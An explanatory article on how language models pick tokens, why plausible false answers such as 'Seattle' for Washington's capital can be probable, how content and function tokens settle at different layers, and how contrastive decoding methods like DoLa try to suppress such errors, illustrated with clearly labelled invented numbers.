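# Token types during text generation and the suppression of plausible but false continuations

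## How a model picks the next token, and why false continuations can be probable

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of documents to assign probabilities to text. To generate text, it scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. A separate rule then uses these scores to pick one token, a step called decoding. The process repeats with that token added to the text.

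Changing that rule requires no retraining and works on models of any size, according to *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026). The survey lists fewer false statements among the benefits researchers have sought from such changes. Reducing false statements is difficult because they can be as fluent as true ones, and the model can assign them an equal or higher probability.

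### From scores to a token

Tokens do not always match words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may read as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

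$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At $T = 1$ the logits stay as they are. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, however absurd it would be as the next word. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) traces part of the incoherence of randomly sampled text to this property of the softmax.

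The prompt "The capital of Washington State is" comes from *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a decoding method meant to make answers more factual. The capital is Olympia, but the best-known city is Seattle. The logits below are invented, and the vocabulary has only five tokens, so that readers can check the arithmetic.

| Next token | Logit | Probability (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
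|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 4.0 | 53.9% | 70.5% | 40.5% | 62.2% | 54.7% |
| Olympia | 3.5 | 32.7% | 25.9% | 31.5% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| the | 2.5 | 12.0% | 3.5% | 19.1% | 0 | 12.2% |
| not | 0.0 | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| purple | −1.0 | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 3.3% | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so here it always writes "Seattle". Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, which gives "Seattle" in about 54 runs out of 100 and "Olympia" in about 33. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution before the draw, and one above 1 flattens it. Truncation sets the probabilities of some candidates to zero and rescales the rest. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities. Nucleus (top-p) truncation keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach p, so it keeps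 more tokens when the distribution is flatter.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus truncation in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which compared ways of generating text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Searching for the most probable passage produced loops, such as the name of one Mexican university repeated over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish, which they blamed on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together receive too much probability. Cutting off the tail gave text that was closer to human writing in likelihood and diversity and that human judges rated well, but these measures don't test whether the text is true.

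In the table, "Seattle" leads in every column. Temperature rescales the probabilities and truncation removes unlikely tokens, but neither changes the ranking. The settings that people choose for cautious output make the false answer *more* likely. "Seattle" is 1.6 times as probable as "Olympia" at T = 1 and 2.7 times as probable at T = 0.5. Both truncation rules also remove "purple" and "not", although "not" could start a true continuation ("not Seattle, as many people assume").

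### Probability and truth are different scales

The five tokens already contain all four combinations of the two scales. "Olympia" is probable and true. "Seattle" is probable and false. "Purple" is improbable and false, and "not", if the sentence goes on as above, is improbable and true. ("The" has no truth value until more words follow it, which is a first hint that a rule against falsehood has no business with some tokens.)

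A plausible but false continuation, such as "Seattle", is a fluent token or phrase that the model gives a high probability but that makes the text untrue or unsupported by its source. The usual term in the literature is "hallucination". OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines the term as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", while *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also includes fluent output that is unsupported or unfaithful to its context.

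The wider definition matters when the prompt contains a document or an image. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separates output that contradicts the source from output that adds to it. If an article gives Olympia as the capital and the model's summary gives Seattle, the summary contradicts its source. If the article never mentions the capital, a sentence naming Olympia is true but still a fault in a strict summary, because nothing in the article supports it.

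In some theoretical work, "true" and "fact" describe the distribution of text rather than the world. Finlayson and Koller (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that truncation at a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has "nonzero true probability", meaning nonzero probability in the text distribution the model is trying to match. People do write that Seattle is the capital of Washington, so "Seattle" would meet this condition despite being false. *Innovation* (2026) observes that in an early mathematical account of hallucination by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a "fact" is any statement the text distribution contains, whether or not it is true. In that sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks.

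Probability carries some information about truth. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the answers to which it gives a 30 per cent probability are right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's histograms for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining, the first training stage, and less so after reinforcement learning. But calibration is measured across many questions, and the most probable answer to any single question can still be false. Gumaan warns that a model may give a guess high probability because of learned patterns.

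### Why training leaves probability on falsehoods

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in existing text. OpenAI explains that statements in this text aren't labeled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to match. Chuang and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism for false continuations, though they caution that nobody fully understands the causes. They suggest that because the training objective heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to text that occurs in the data, the model spreads probability widely, including to sentences that contradict facts in the same data. The model may also have learned only a surface pattern. For example, it may wrongly continue "The capital of Washington State is" with "Seattle" because a city name fits there and Seattle is the one that appears most often with Washington. Some training documents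 also contain errors, which models repeat.

Clean data would not cure this. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate of a pretrained model even when every training document is correct. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E. Now set the model a different task, telling valid statements from errors, on a test that is half valid statements from the training distribution and half errors drawn evenly from E. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

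$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of errors in what the model generates, err_iiv ("is it valid") is its error rate on the test, and δ measures miscalibration: the gap between the probability that the model gives to all accepted statements together and the probability that the training distribution gives them.

The factor of two comes from comparing statements' shares of the test with the probabilities the model gives them. A wrongly accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. Wrongly rejected valid statements also imply errors. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements as a group about as much probability as the training data do. Each valid statement in that group can have only a small part of this probability, so the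 rest must go to errors. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

A calibrated model therefore generates errors wherever validity is hard to learn. The clearest example is a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since he was born in autumn. For such facts, the error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, minus small corrections. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the number of things seen only once. If a fifth of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. With 364 wrong dates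 per person and a hundred million training examples, the corrections come to two percentage points, plus δ.

Olympia does not fit this account very well. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to the 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) remark that models rarely err on country capitals, which appear often in the data. The capital of an American state is presumably not a rare fact either, so a strong current model probably gets it right. "Seattle" is therefore more useful for illustrating the error, in which a wrong answer is slightly more probable than the right one, than as a typical instance of it. Still, frequent mention does not guarantee accuracy. Book and article references usually turn up in several places, and models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause there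 is a poor representation, in that the neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

The training stages after pretraining should remove such errors, and the same paper points to how developers score models as a reason they persist. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and only 20.8 per cent wrongly, because it declined to answer the rest, but it still ranks below o4-mini on accuracy. When the question stated that only correct answers earn credit, which made guessing sensible, GPT-5-mini guessed too and did slightly better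 than o4-mini, with 21.8 per cent correct against 20.2.

The 2026 paper also reports a test of a simple remedy on four frontier models, which was to ask each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell in all four models, but so did accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro's dropping from 71 to 61 per cent. When the questions announced a one-point penalty for errors, the remedy raised every model's score. These results are good evidence about which model a leaderboard would favour, but weaker evidence about how probabilities change during training, since the experiments didn't involve training a model under each scoring rule and OpenAI itself says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

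### What the tests measure, and what a decoding rule could do

Five benchmarks supply most of the scores by which researchers judge decoding methods against falsehood.

- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite a common misconception, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person, and checks whether the answers are true.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words and counts correct final answers.
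- StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps of reasoning.
- POPE asks a model that reads images whether a named object is in the picture.
- CHAIR measures how many of the objects named in a model's image captions are absent from the picture, so a lower figure is better.

Chuang and colleagues note that a model can get a perfect truth score on TruthfulQA by answering "I have no comment" to every question, so the free-answer version also scores how informative the answers are.

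A decoding rule could correct only one of the two running examples. For the birthday of someone whose date the training data never mention, the right answer has no more support in the model's numbers than the 364 wrong ones, so no rule can recover it by adjusting those numbers. The sensible output is "I don't know". In the Washington case, the right answer is slightly less probable than the wrong one, and a rule that lowered "Seattle" enough would put the right answer first. Temperature and truncation cannot do this because they keep the candidates in the same order. Contrastive methods can change the order because they subtract a weaker prediction from the model's own. They usually add an adaptive threshold so that the subtraction does not promote an implausible token like "purple". But the rule has no outside source of facts, and it applies at every step, to "the" as well as to "Seattle".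 Can a rule that uses only the model's own numbers lower the false candidate without affecting the true one or the surrounding prose?

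## Content, function and prompt-dependent tokens

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Washington State and it answers, "Olympia is the capital of Washington State." Only "Olympia" could easily have been wrong, because "is", "the" and "of" serve the grammar, and "capital" and "Washington State" repeat the question. A decoding rule that could distinguish these types of tokens might lower the probability of doubtful names and leave the rest of the prose alone. But it would have to identify the types while the model is still writing, and the types would have to match the risk of error, which they do only roughly.

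### Open and closed word classes

Linguists distinguish content words, which belong to open classes that often gain new members (nouns, verbs and adjectives), from function words, which belong to closed classes that rarely do (articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs). In generated text, a content token conveys a name, object, number, action or property, while a function token has a mainly grammatical role.

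In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) compared annotated text in 186 languages and found that function words make up a small part of the vocabulary but a disproportionately large part of running text. For their English experiments, they collected words from five closed classes (determiners, prepositions, two kinds of conjunction, and auxiliaries) and dropped the rare ones. This left a list of 116 words, which looks short enough to build easily into a decoding rule.

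They concede, though, that the boundary is not always clear, and whether a statement is true often depends on the unclear cases. They count numerals as content words, although Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme they use, treats numerals as a closed class. This helps in finding falsehoods, since wrong dates and quantities are typical factual errors. "First" is an adjective in the same scheme and so counts as content, although it functions as a number. "Not" is a particle, which makes it a function word in the comparison of languages, but particles are not among the five classes behind the English list. The "No" that answers a question is an interjection, which is an open class, while the "no" in "no evidence" is a determiner, which is a closed class.

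Spatial prepositions pose a different problem, because the test classifies them clearly but unhelpfully. *LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the words of the question "What is the most popular sport in Japan?" into conceptual tokens ("most", "popular", "sport", "Japan") and functional ones ("what", "is", "the", "in"). "In" does little harm there, but in an image caption, "in", "on" and "under" state where an object is, and any of them can be false.

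Researchers don't agree about punctuation either. Yang and colleagues leave it out of their count, and LayerCake puts it in a separate group with the marker that opens the text. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) counts commas as function tokens. In its experiments, inserting commas at clause boundaries reduced the degradation of a model's predictions. This effect was specific to function tokens when compared with matched content tokens. Results about "function tokens" from different papers may therefore concern different sets of tokens.

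Word pieces are the hardest case for the test, because word classes apply to words and a model writes tokens. If a tokenizer splits "Soyinka" into three pieces, the middle piece has no class. The practical solution is to give every piece the class of its whole word, but this hides a difference in risk between the pieces, because the first largely determines which name the model will write and the others mostly complete it.

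### Two meanings of "prompt-dependent"

A copied token repeats something in the prompt, as "Washington State" does in the answer above. Once a model has begun to restate a question, the next word is usually easy to predict. An evidence-dependent token's probability changes markedly when someone removes the relevant document, image or instruction. These tokens also depend on the prompt, but they are not reliably easy to predict.

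The log ratio of a token's probability with and without the evidence measures how much the evidence matters:

$$r(x) = \log \frac{p(x \mid q, e, y)}{p(x \mid q, y)}$$

Here $x$ is a candidate token, $q$ is the question, $e$ is the evidence and $y$ is the answer so far. A ratio of zero means the evidence makes no difference. Suppose the prompt also contains an article that gives Olympia as the capital. Below, the probabilities without the article come from the earlier invented example, and those with the article are also invented.

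| Next token | Without the article | With the article | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 53.9% | 6.0% | −2.20 |
| Olympia | 32.7% | 90.0% | +1.01 |
| the | 12.0% | 3.5% | −1.23 |
| not | 1.0% | 0.4% | −0.92 |
| purple | 0.4% | 0.1% | −1.39 |

The article makes "Olympia" 2.75 times as probable and reduces the probability of "Seattle" to about a ninth of what it was. The probability of "The" also falls, although nothing in the article contradicts it, because probabilities add up to one and that of "Olympia" has risen. A negative log ratio alone is therefore weak evidence that a token conflicts with the source. One token earlier, the probability of "is" might be 93 per cent without the article and 95 per cent with it, a log ratio of 0.02.

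Models contradict a source at steps like the one in the table, where the article supports a different token from the one the model would otherwise predict. Suppose the article had shifted the probabilities less, to 48 per cent for "Seattle" and 45 per cent for "Olympia". The log ratio would still be higher for "Olympia" (+0.32) than for "Seattle" (−0.12), but greedy decoding would choose "Seattle" and contradict the article.

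"Olympia" is also a copied token here, since it appears in the article, so the result depends on what is removed. Without the whole prompt, "Washington State" would become improbable too, and every copied word would look evidence-dependent. Removing only the article and keeping the question identifies the tokens that depend on the article. The ratio measures the article's influence on a token, not whether the token is true. If the article wrongly named Seattle, "Seattle" would get the positive ratio.

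### How the types show inside a model

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every position in the text, and an output step turns the last layer's numbers into logits. Researchers can also apply the output step after an earlier layer, such as layer 10, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that this shows what information is present at a layer, and that later layers may overwrite the token ranked first at layer 10. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the method assumes the middle layers' numbers are in the format the output step expects, and that it yields only correlations.

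To compare an early prediction $p$ with the final one $q$, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how far each of them lies from their average, $m = \frac{1}{2}(p + q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence ranges from 0 for identical predictions to log 2, about 0.69, for predictions that share no tokens. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) cites the stability of this range as an advantage. If an early layer gave "Seattle" 90 per cent and "Olympia" 10 per cent, and the final layer gave the reverse, the divergence would be 0.37.

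Chuang and colleagues applied this measure to LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, as it answered a question with "Wole Soyinka was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in 1986." For the name and the year, the divergence from the final layer stayed extremely high even in the upper layers. The divergence became very small from the middle layers on for function words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, such as "Nobel Prize". The researchers infer that the model has already determined these easier tokens by the middle layers, but may still be adding factual knowledge to its predictions of the name and year in the upper layers. This is why DoLa subtracts an early layer's prediction from the final one.

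Because one sentence is weak evidence, the researchers ran a larger check on the validation set of CoNLL-2003, about 3,250 examples in which annotators have marked the names. For each token, they found which even-numbered layer's prediction differed most from the final layer's. Layer 0 is the word embedding, before any transformer layer. The table groups their results.

| Layer furthest from the final prediction | Name tokens | Other tokens |
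|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 35.6% | 75.6% |
| Layers 2 to 18 | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Layers 20 to 30 | 59.3% | 22.1% |

The difference is large, but a late maximum would still be a poor way to identify names. If one token in six were part of a name, only about 35 per cent of the tokens with a late maximum would be part of one, because other tokens are so much more numerous. The "other" group includes verbs, common nouns and numbers as well as function words, so the check does not compare content tokens with function tokens. It also covers only one model.

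Chuang and colleagues note another weakness. They fed human-written sentences into LLaMA-7B and recorded its prediction at each position, so the model may have predicted a name where the human writer used an ordinary word, or the reverse. They say that labelling the model's own output would be more accurate but more expensive.

### Replications and newer models

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, came close to that better test. They had four models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) predict the next word after 100,000 Wikipedia passage openings for each word class, then classified each predicted word. They traced these words back through the layers with the "tuned lens", which uses a small trained conversion for each layer to put its numbers into the final layer's format. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners first ranked top at around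 layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top-ranked token matched the final prediction almost twice as often when that prediction was a determiner, preposition or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

The difference between function and content words has therefore held up in more than one model and with a better measurement method. Gupta and colleagues also offer another explanation for why "the" appears to be predicted early. Common words rank high in early layers whatever the sentence, so when the right word is a common one, the model seems to have settled on it early. In Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token at the first layer is one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75 per cent of cases, whereas only about a third of final predictions are. Later layers overturn almost 80 per cent of those first-layer choices.

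In the same work, when Pythia-6.9B gave a correct three-token answer, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. The last piece of a name can thus settle almost as early as a function word, which may partly explain why layer 0 was the most distant layer for over a third of the name tokens in CoNLL-2003. In all four models, the second token of wrong two-token answers also settled earlier than the first, so a false name also becomes easier to complete once it has been started.

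The newest of these models dates from 2024, and the middle layers of later models reveal less about the final output. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, compared models from Llama2 to Llama4 and from Qwen2 to Qwen3, among others. In Llama2-7B, the similarity between the middle layers and the final one rises early and smoothly. In Llama3-8B and the Qwen models, it stays low for most layers and climbs sharply near the end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B is an exception because its logits resemble the final ones throughout. *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* (2026) tested the 36-layer Qwen3-8B on 5,000 items and found that the top token matched the final choice in 1.4 per cent of cases after layer 24, 32 per cent after layer 32 and 78 per cent after layer 35.

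Part of the trouble may come from how DoLa reads early layers. It applies the output step to them directly, without the tuned lens, and Gupta and colleagues consider such readings hard to trust. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that training an ordinary model never optimises its middle layers to produce well-formed predictions. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, showed how little information these early predictions can contain. On 1,000 trivia prompts, the ones DoLa drew from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) of 11.75, where an even spread over the model's entire vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give 11.76. The full model's predictions averaged 1.37. The early and full-model predictions shared, on average, fewer than one of their 25 top-ranked tokens.

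When an early prediction is that flat, its divergence from the final one depends mostly on how concentrated the final prediction is. Confident predictions of "the" and "Olympia" would then look equally distant from it, and the divergence could not separate function tokens from content tokens. Whether this happens generally in models from 2025 and 2026 is still open, because Wei and colleagues and *Layer-Level Control* do not break their results down by word class. Gupta and colleagues did not test copied words separately, so the evidence that copied words settle early is still Chuang and colleagues' single worked example.

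### When a function word carries the falsehood

Even a perfect detector of content tokens would only roughly identify where a false statement is likely. In one of Chuang and colleagues' examples, LLaMA-33B answered a question about contacting the dead by recommending séances, Ouija boards and mediums. With DoLa it answered, "There is no known scientific way for the living to communicate with the dead." Removing "no" would make that sentence false without changing any content word. A rule that left all function tokens alone could not protect that word.

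Small words can reverse or distort a claim in many other ways. "The patient took the drug before the operation" and "after the operation" differ by one closed-class word, as do "all of the trials" and "some of the trials". In the image benchmark POPE, every error is a wrong "yes" or "no". Such words can also be evidence-dependent. If a report states that a treatment did not work, removing the report may lower the probability of "not" more than that of any other token in a summary.

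Content tokens are not always risky either. The name "Nobel Prize" is clearly content, but in LLaMA-7B's answer it was safely copied from the question. Once the model has written "Wole", the rest of "Wole Soyinka" is probably safe too. A rule that suppressed names everywhere would interfere with many tokens that needed no correction.

Gupta and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions suggest that the depth at which a token settles depends more on the difficulty of the choice than on the class of the word. In the first half of the layers, the valid answers A, B, C and D moved to the top of the ranking. In the second half, the leading option kept changing. The option letter "A" is spelled like the article, but here the model settled on it late and with uncertainty. To test whether the two phases were real, the researchers took the model's activations from a sentiment question, whose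 answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted them while it was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still chose a letter after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. Unlike readings of the middle layers, this experiment intervenes in the computation, so it provides evidence about cause.

Word class is still a useful rough guide. Names, dates and quantities most obviously require factual knowledge, whereas articles such as "the" seldom determine whether a sentence is true. Neither Chuang and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues count errors by word class, so it is unknown how many errors a rule applied only to content tokens would miss.

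### The type of a token not yet written

Token types are also hard to use in a decoding rule because the rule has to act before the model picks a token. After "The capital of Washington State is", the candidates are of different types. In the invented example, two place names together have 86.6 per cent of the probability, "the" and "not" together have 13 per cent, and "purple" has the rest. The step can't be classed as a content step or a function step until the model has picked one of these candidates.

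A rule could classify the whole step as a content step because its leading candidate is "Seattle", but then it would also act on "the" and "not". It could instead classify each candidate separately. If it halves the weight of every content candidate and leaves the function candidates alone, then after rescaling "the" rises from 12.0 to 21.2 per cent and "not" from 1.0 to 1.8, while "Seattle" remains exactly 1.6 times as probable as "Olympia". The penalty favours function words and does not help the true answer, "Olympia". It may only postpone the falsehood, because a sentence that continues with "the" can still end in "the city of Seattle".

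Some candidate tokens don't have a type yet. "In" might be a complete preposition or the start of a longer word, depending on how the model divides words, and "no" could be a determiner or an answer. People and automatic taggers resolve such cases by looking at the rest of the sentence, which the model hasn't written yet.

All the measurements above avoided this problem by classifying words that were already known. The CoNLL-2003 labels belong to finished sentences, and Gupta and colleagues let the model produce a word before they classified it and traced it back through the layers. When a model is generating a new sentence, the next word is not yet known at layer 5. "The" may rank first there because the model will write it, or only because it is a common word.

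A method can avoid this difficulty by sorting tokens that are already in the text. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) measured how much each input word contributes to a model's prediction through each layer. The difference between content and function words was largest in the early layers and shrank with depth. Wu and colleagues likewise sort only the words of the prompt. In Llama 2-7B, the first token of the answer drew mostly on punctuation in layers 0 to 4 and increasingly on conceptual tokens in layers 5 to 16, while functional tokens received little attention throughout. These types are available before the model writes anything, but they describe the prompt, so you can't tell from "Japan" being a content token whether the next token will be "Baseball" or "The".

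## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weaker prediction

Contrastive decoding treats every candidate token alike, so it doesn't have to classify a token before the model has written it. At each step it compares two predictions for the same position. The expert is the prediction to be improved, and the amateur is a deliberately weaker one. A candidate scores well if the expert gives it a much higher probability than the amateur does.

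Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Contrastive Decoding* to improve the stories and articles that language models write. They had noticed that large models often have faults such as repeating themselves and drifting off topic, and that small models have the same faults to a greater degree. In their example, the large model gives a lot of probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text has already used, and only 10 per cent to "1961", a correct continuation. Subtracting a small model's prediction puts "1961" well ahead. Their tests measured coherence, fluency and variety, so they don't show whether the subtraction also reduces falsehoods.

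### The argument and its two premises

The first premise is that the amateur shares the expert's error. Whatever leads the expert to predict "Seattle" as the capital of Washington State, such as how often the two names appear together, should lead a weaker predictor to do the same. The second premise is that the amateur favors the error over the correct answer more strongly than the expert does, because predicting "Olympia" depends on knowledge that the amateur mostly lacks. If both hold, subtracting the amateur's prediction lowers the score of "Seattle" relative to that of "Olympia".

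If the first premise fails, the subtraction penalizes the wrong tokens. Li and colleagues considered using an n-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of short word sequences, as the amateur. They found that it makes too many errors of its own for the subtraction to isolate the expert's errors. In the extreme case, the amateur spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, so every candidate loses the same amount and the expert's top-ranked token stays first.

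A failure of the second premise is worse, because the subtraction then lowers the score of the true continuation at least as much as that of the false one. Small models get much of grammar and common sense right, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that penalising everything an amateur favours would penalise these correct predictions too. They limit this effect with the adaptive plausibility threshold, which drops candidates to which the expert assigns a low probability.

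Li and colleagues also interpret the method as communication between a knowledgeable speaker and a less informed listener, in which the speaker should say relevant things that the listener could not have predicted. This is a sensible aim for a story, but it helps with facts only when the predictable answer is false, which is not the case for most well-known facts.

### Two scoring rules

Li and colleagues score each candidate $x$ by the difference between two log probabilities:

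$$s_1(x) = \log p_{\text{exp}}(x) - \log p_{\text{ama}}(x)$$

Many later methods use logits and a contrast strength α:

$$s_2(x) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{exp}}(x) - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{ama}}(x) = \ell_{\text{exp}}(x) + \alpha\,\Delta(x)$$

where $\Delta(x) = \ell_{\text{exp}}(x) - \ell_{\text{ama}}(x)$ is the gap between the expert's and the amateur's logits. Log probabilities differ from logits only by a constant that is the same for every candidate in a prediction, so the first rule ranks candidates by the gap alone. The second starts from the expert's own logit and adds α times the gap.

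The two rules can therefore choose different tokens. The expert logits below come from the earlier invented example, and the amateur logits are also invented.

| Next token | Expert logit | Amateur logit | Gap (ranking under the first rule) | Second rule, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Olympia | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| the | 2.5 | 2.6 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| not | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
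| purple | −1.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Under the second rule, "Olympia" ranks first, and its probability rises from 33 to 68 per cent. Under the first rule, "purple" ranks first because the amateur gives it an even lower probability than the expert does. The first rule is hardly usable without a threshold, which would remove "purple" here. The second rule would also rank "purple" above "Olympia" at any α above 9.

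When the two predictions agree completely, the first rule scores every candidate zero, so it can't separate good tokens from bad ones. The second rule returns the expert's logits unchanged, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) point out for their own version of it in *Trusting Your Evidence*.

*Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Sheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a third form, in which a weight λ multiplies only the amateur's log probability. Dividing the second rule by 1 + α gives this form with λ = α/(1 + α), so the two rank tokens identically. An α of 1 thus corresponds to a λ of 0.5, while a λ of 1 gives the first rule, so two papers that both report a strength of 1 may be applying quite different corrections. When the model samples, the second rule also sharpens the distribution because it multiplies every score by 1 + α, which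 at α = 1 is equivalent to halving the temperature.

### When the true candidate gains on the false one

Take a true candidate A and a false candidate B at the same step. Under the second rule, A's score is its expert logit plus α times its gap, and the same goes for B. Subtracting B's score from A's, and then taking away the difference that the expert's logits already had, leaves

$$[s_2(A) - s_2(B)] - [\ell_{\text{exp}}(A) - \ell_{\text{exp}}(B)] = \alpha\,(\Delta_A - \Delta_B)$$

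Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, use this equation to state the condition for a useful contrast: A gains on B only if A's gap is larger than B's. Written out in logits, the condition is that

$$\ell_{\text{ama}}(B) - \ell_{\text{ama}}(A) > \ell_{\text{exp}}(B) - \ell_{\text{exp}}(A)$$

For the subtraction to help, the amateur has to give the false candidate a higher probability relative to the true one than the expert does. It only has to be worse than the expert on this pair, and being a bad predictor in general isn't enough.

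In the table, the amateur scores "Seattle" 2.0 higher than "Olympia", while the expert scores it only 0.5 higher. Because these gaps differ by 1.5, contrastive decoding shifts the comparison toward "Olympia" by 1.5α. "Olympia" overtakes "Seattle" only if this shift exceeds the expert's gap of 0.5, which requires α to be above one third.

The subtraction can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a better expert gives 4.0 to "Olympia", the right answer, and 3.5 to "Seattle", while the amateur gives them 4.0 and 2.0. The gap between expert and amateur is 0 for "Olympia" and 1.5 for "Seattle". At α = 1 the scores are therefore 4.0 and 5.0, and greedy decoding picks "Seattle". "Olympia" was 1.6 times as probable as "Seattle" before the subtraction, but afterwards "Seattle" is 2.7 times as probable as "Olympia". This could happen with an easy fact that the amateur has learned well,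 if the expert spreads its probability over more alternatives.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark to measure the condition directly in models that read images. Each of its 2,000 pictures comes with five named objects, some present and some absent, and the absent ones include objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. They average the gap over the present objects and subtract the average over the absent ones, using raw logits before any threshold is applied. Some contrastive methods consistently moved the logits towards the objects present, while others made strong corrections but also introduced more errors. This helps explain why raising α improved some methods and degraded others, because α only scales the correction and a wrong correction does more harm when α is higher.

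### Weakening the model

The original amateur was a smaller model from the same family. Li and colleagues paired the 13-billion-parameter OPT model with the 125-million-parameter one, and report that text quality improved as the difference in size grew. Choosing an amateur is harder for factual and reasoning tasks. Chuang and colleagues tried several small amateurs on school arithmetic, and even the better ones mostly gave no improvement over ordinary decoding.

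DoLa, their own method, uses an early layer of the expert as the amateur. The algorithm has a preparatory stage and a stage that it repeats for every token:

1. Divide the layers into two to four blocks, depending on the size of the model, and choose the block that works best on a validation set. For the 80-layer LLaMA-65B the blocks contain 20 layers each.
2. At each new token, compute a prediction from every even-numbered layer in the chosen block.
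3. Measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each of these predictions and the final one, and take the layer with the largest divergence as the amateur.
4. Drop the candidates that fail the threshold, score the rest by the first rule, and turn the scores back into probabilities.

The method also penalizes repeated tokens, because the contrast sometimes made the model repeat earlier sentences. It increased decoding time by only 1 to 8 per cent, since the early layers have to run anyway.

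In Chuang and colleagues' illustration, the probability of "Seattle" stays about the same from layer to layer, while that of "Olympia" rises in the upper layers. The pairwise condition requires this pattern, but choosing the layer of maximum divergence doesn't guarantee it, because the divergence is computed over the whole vocabulary and doesn't indicate which of two names is correct.

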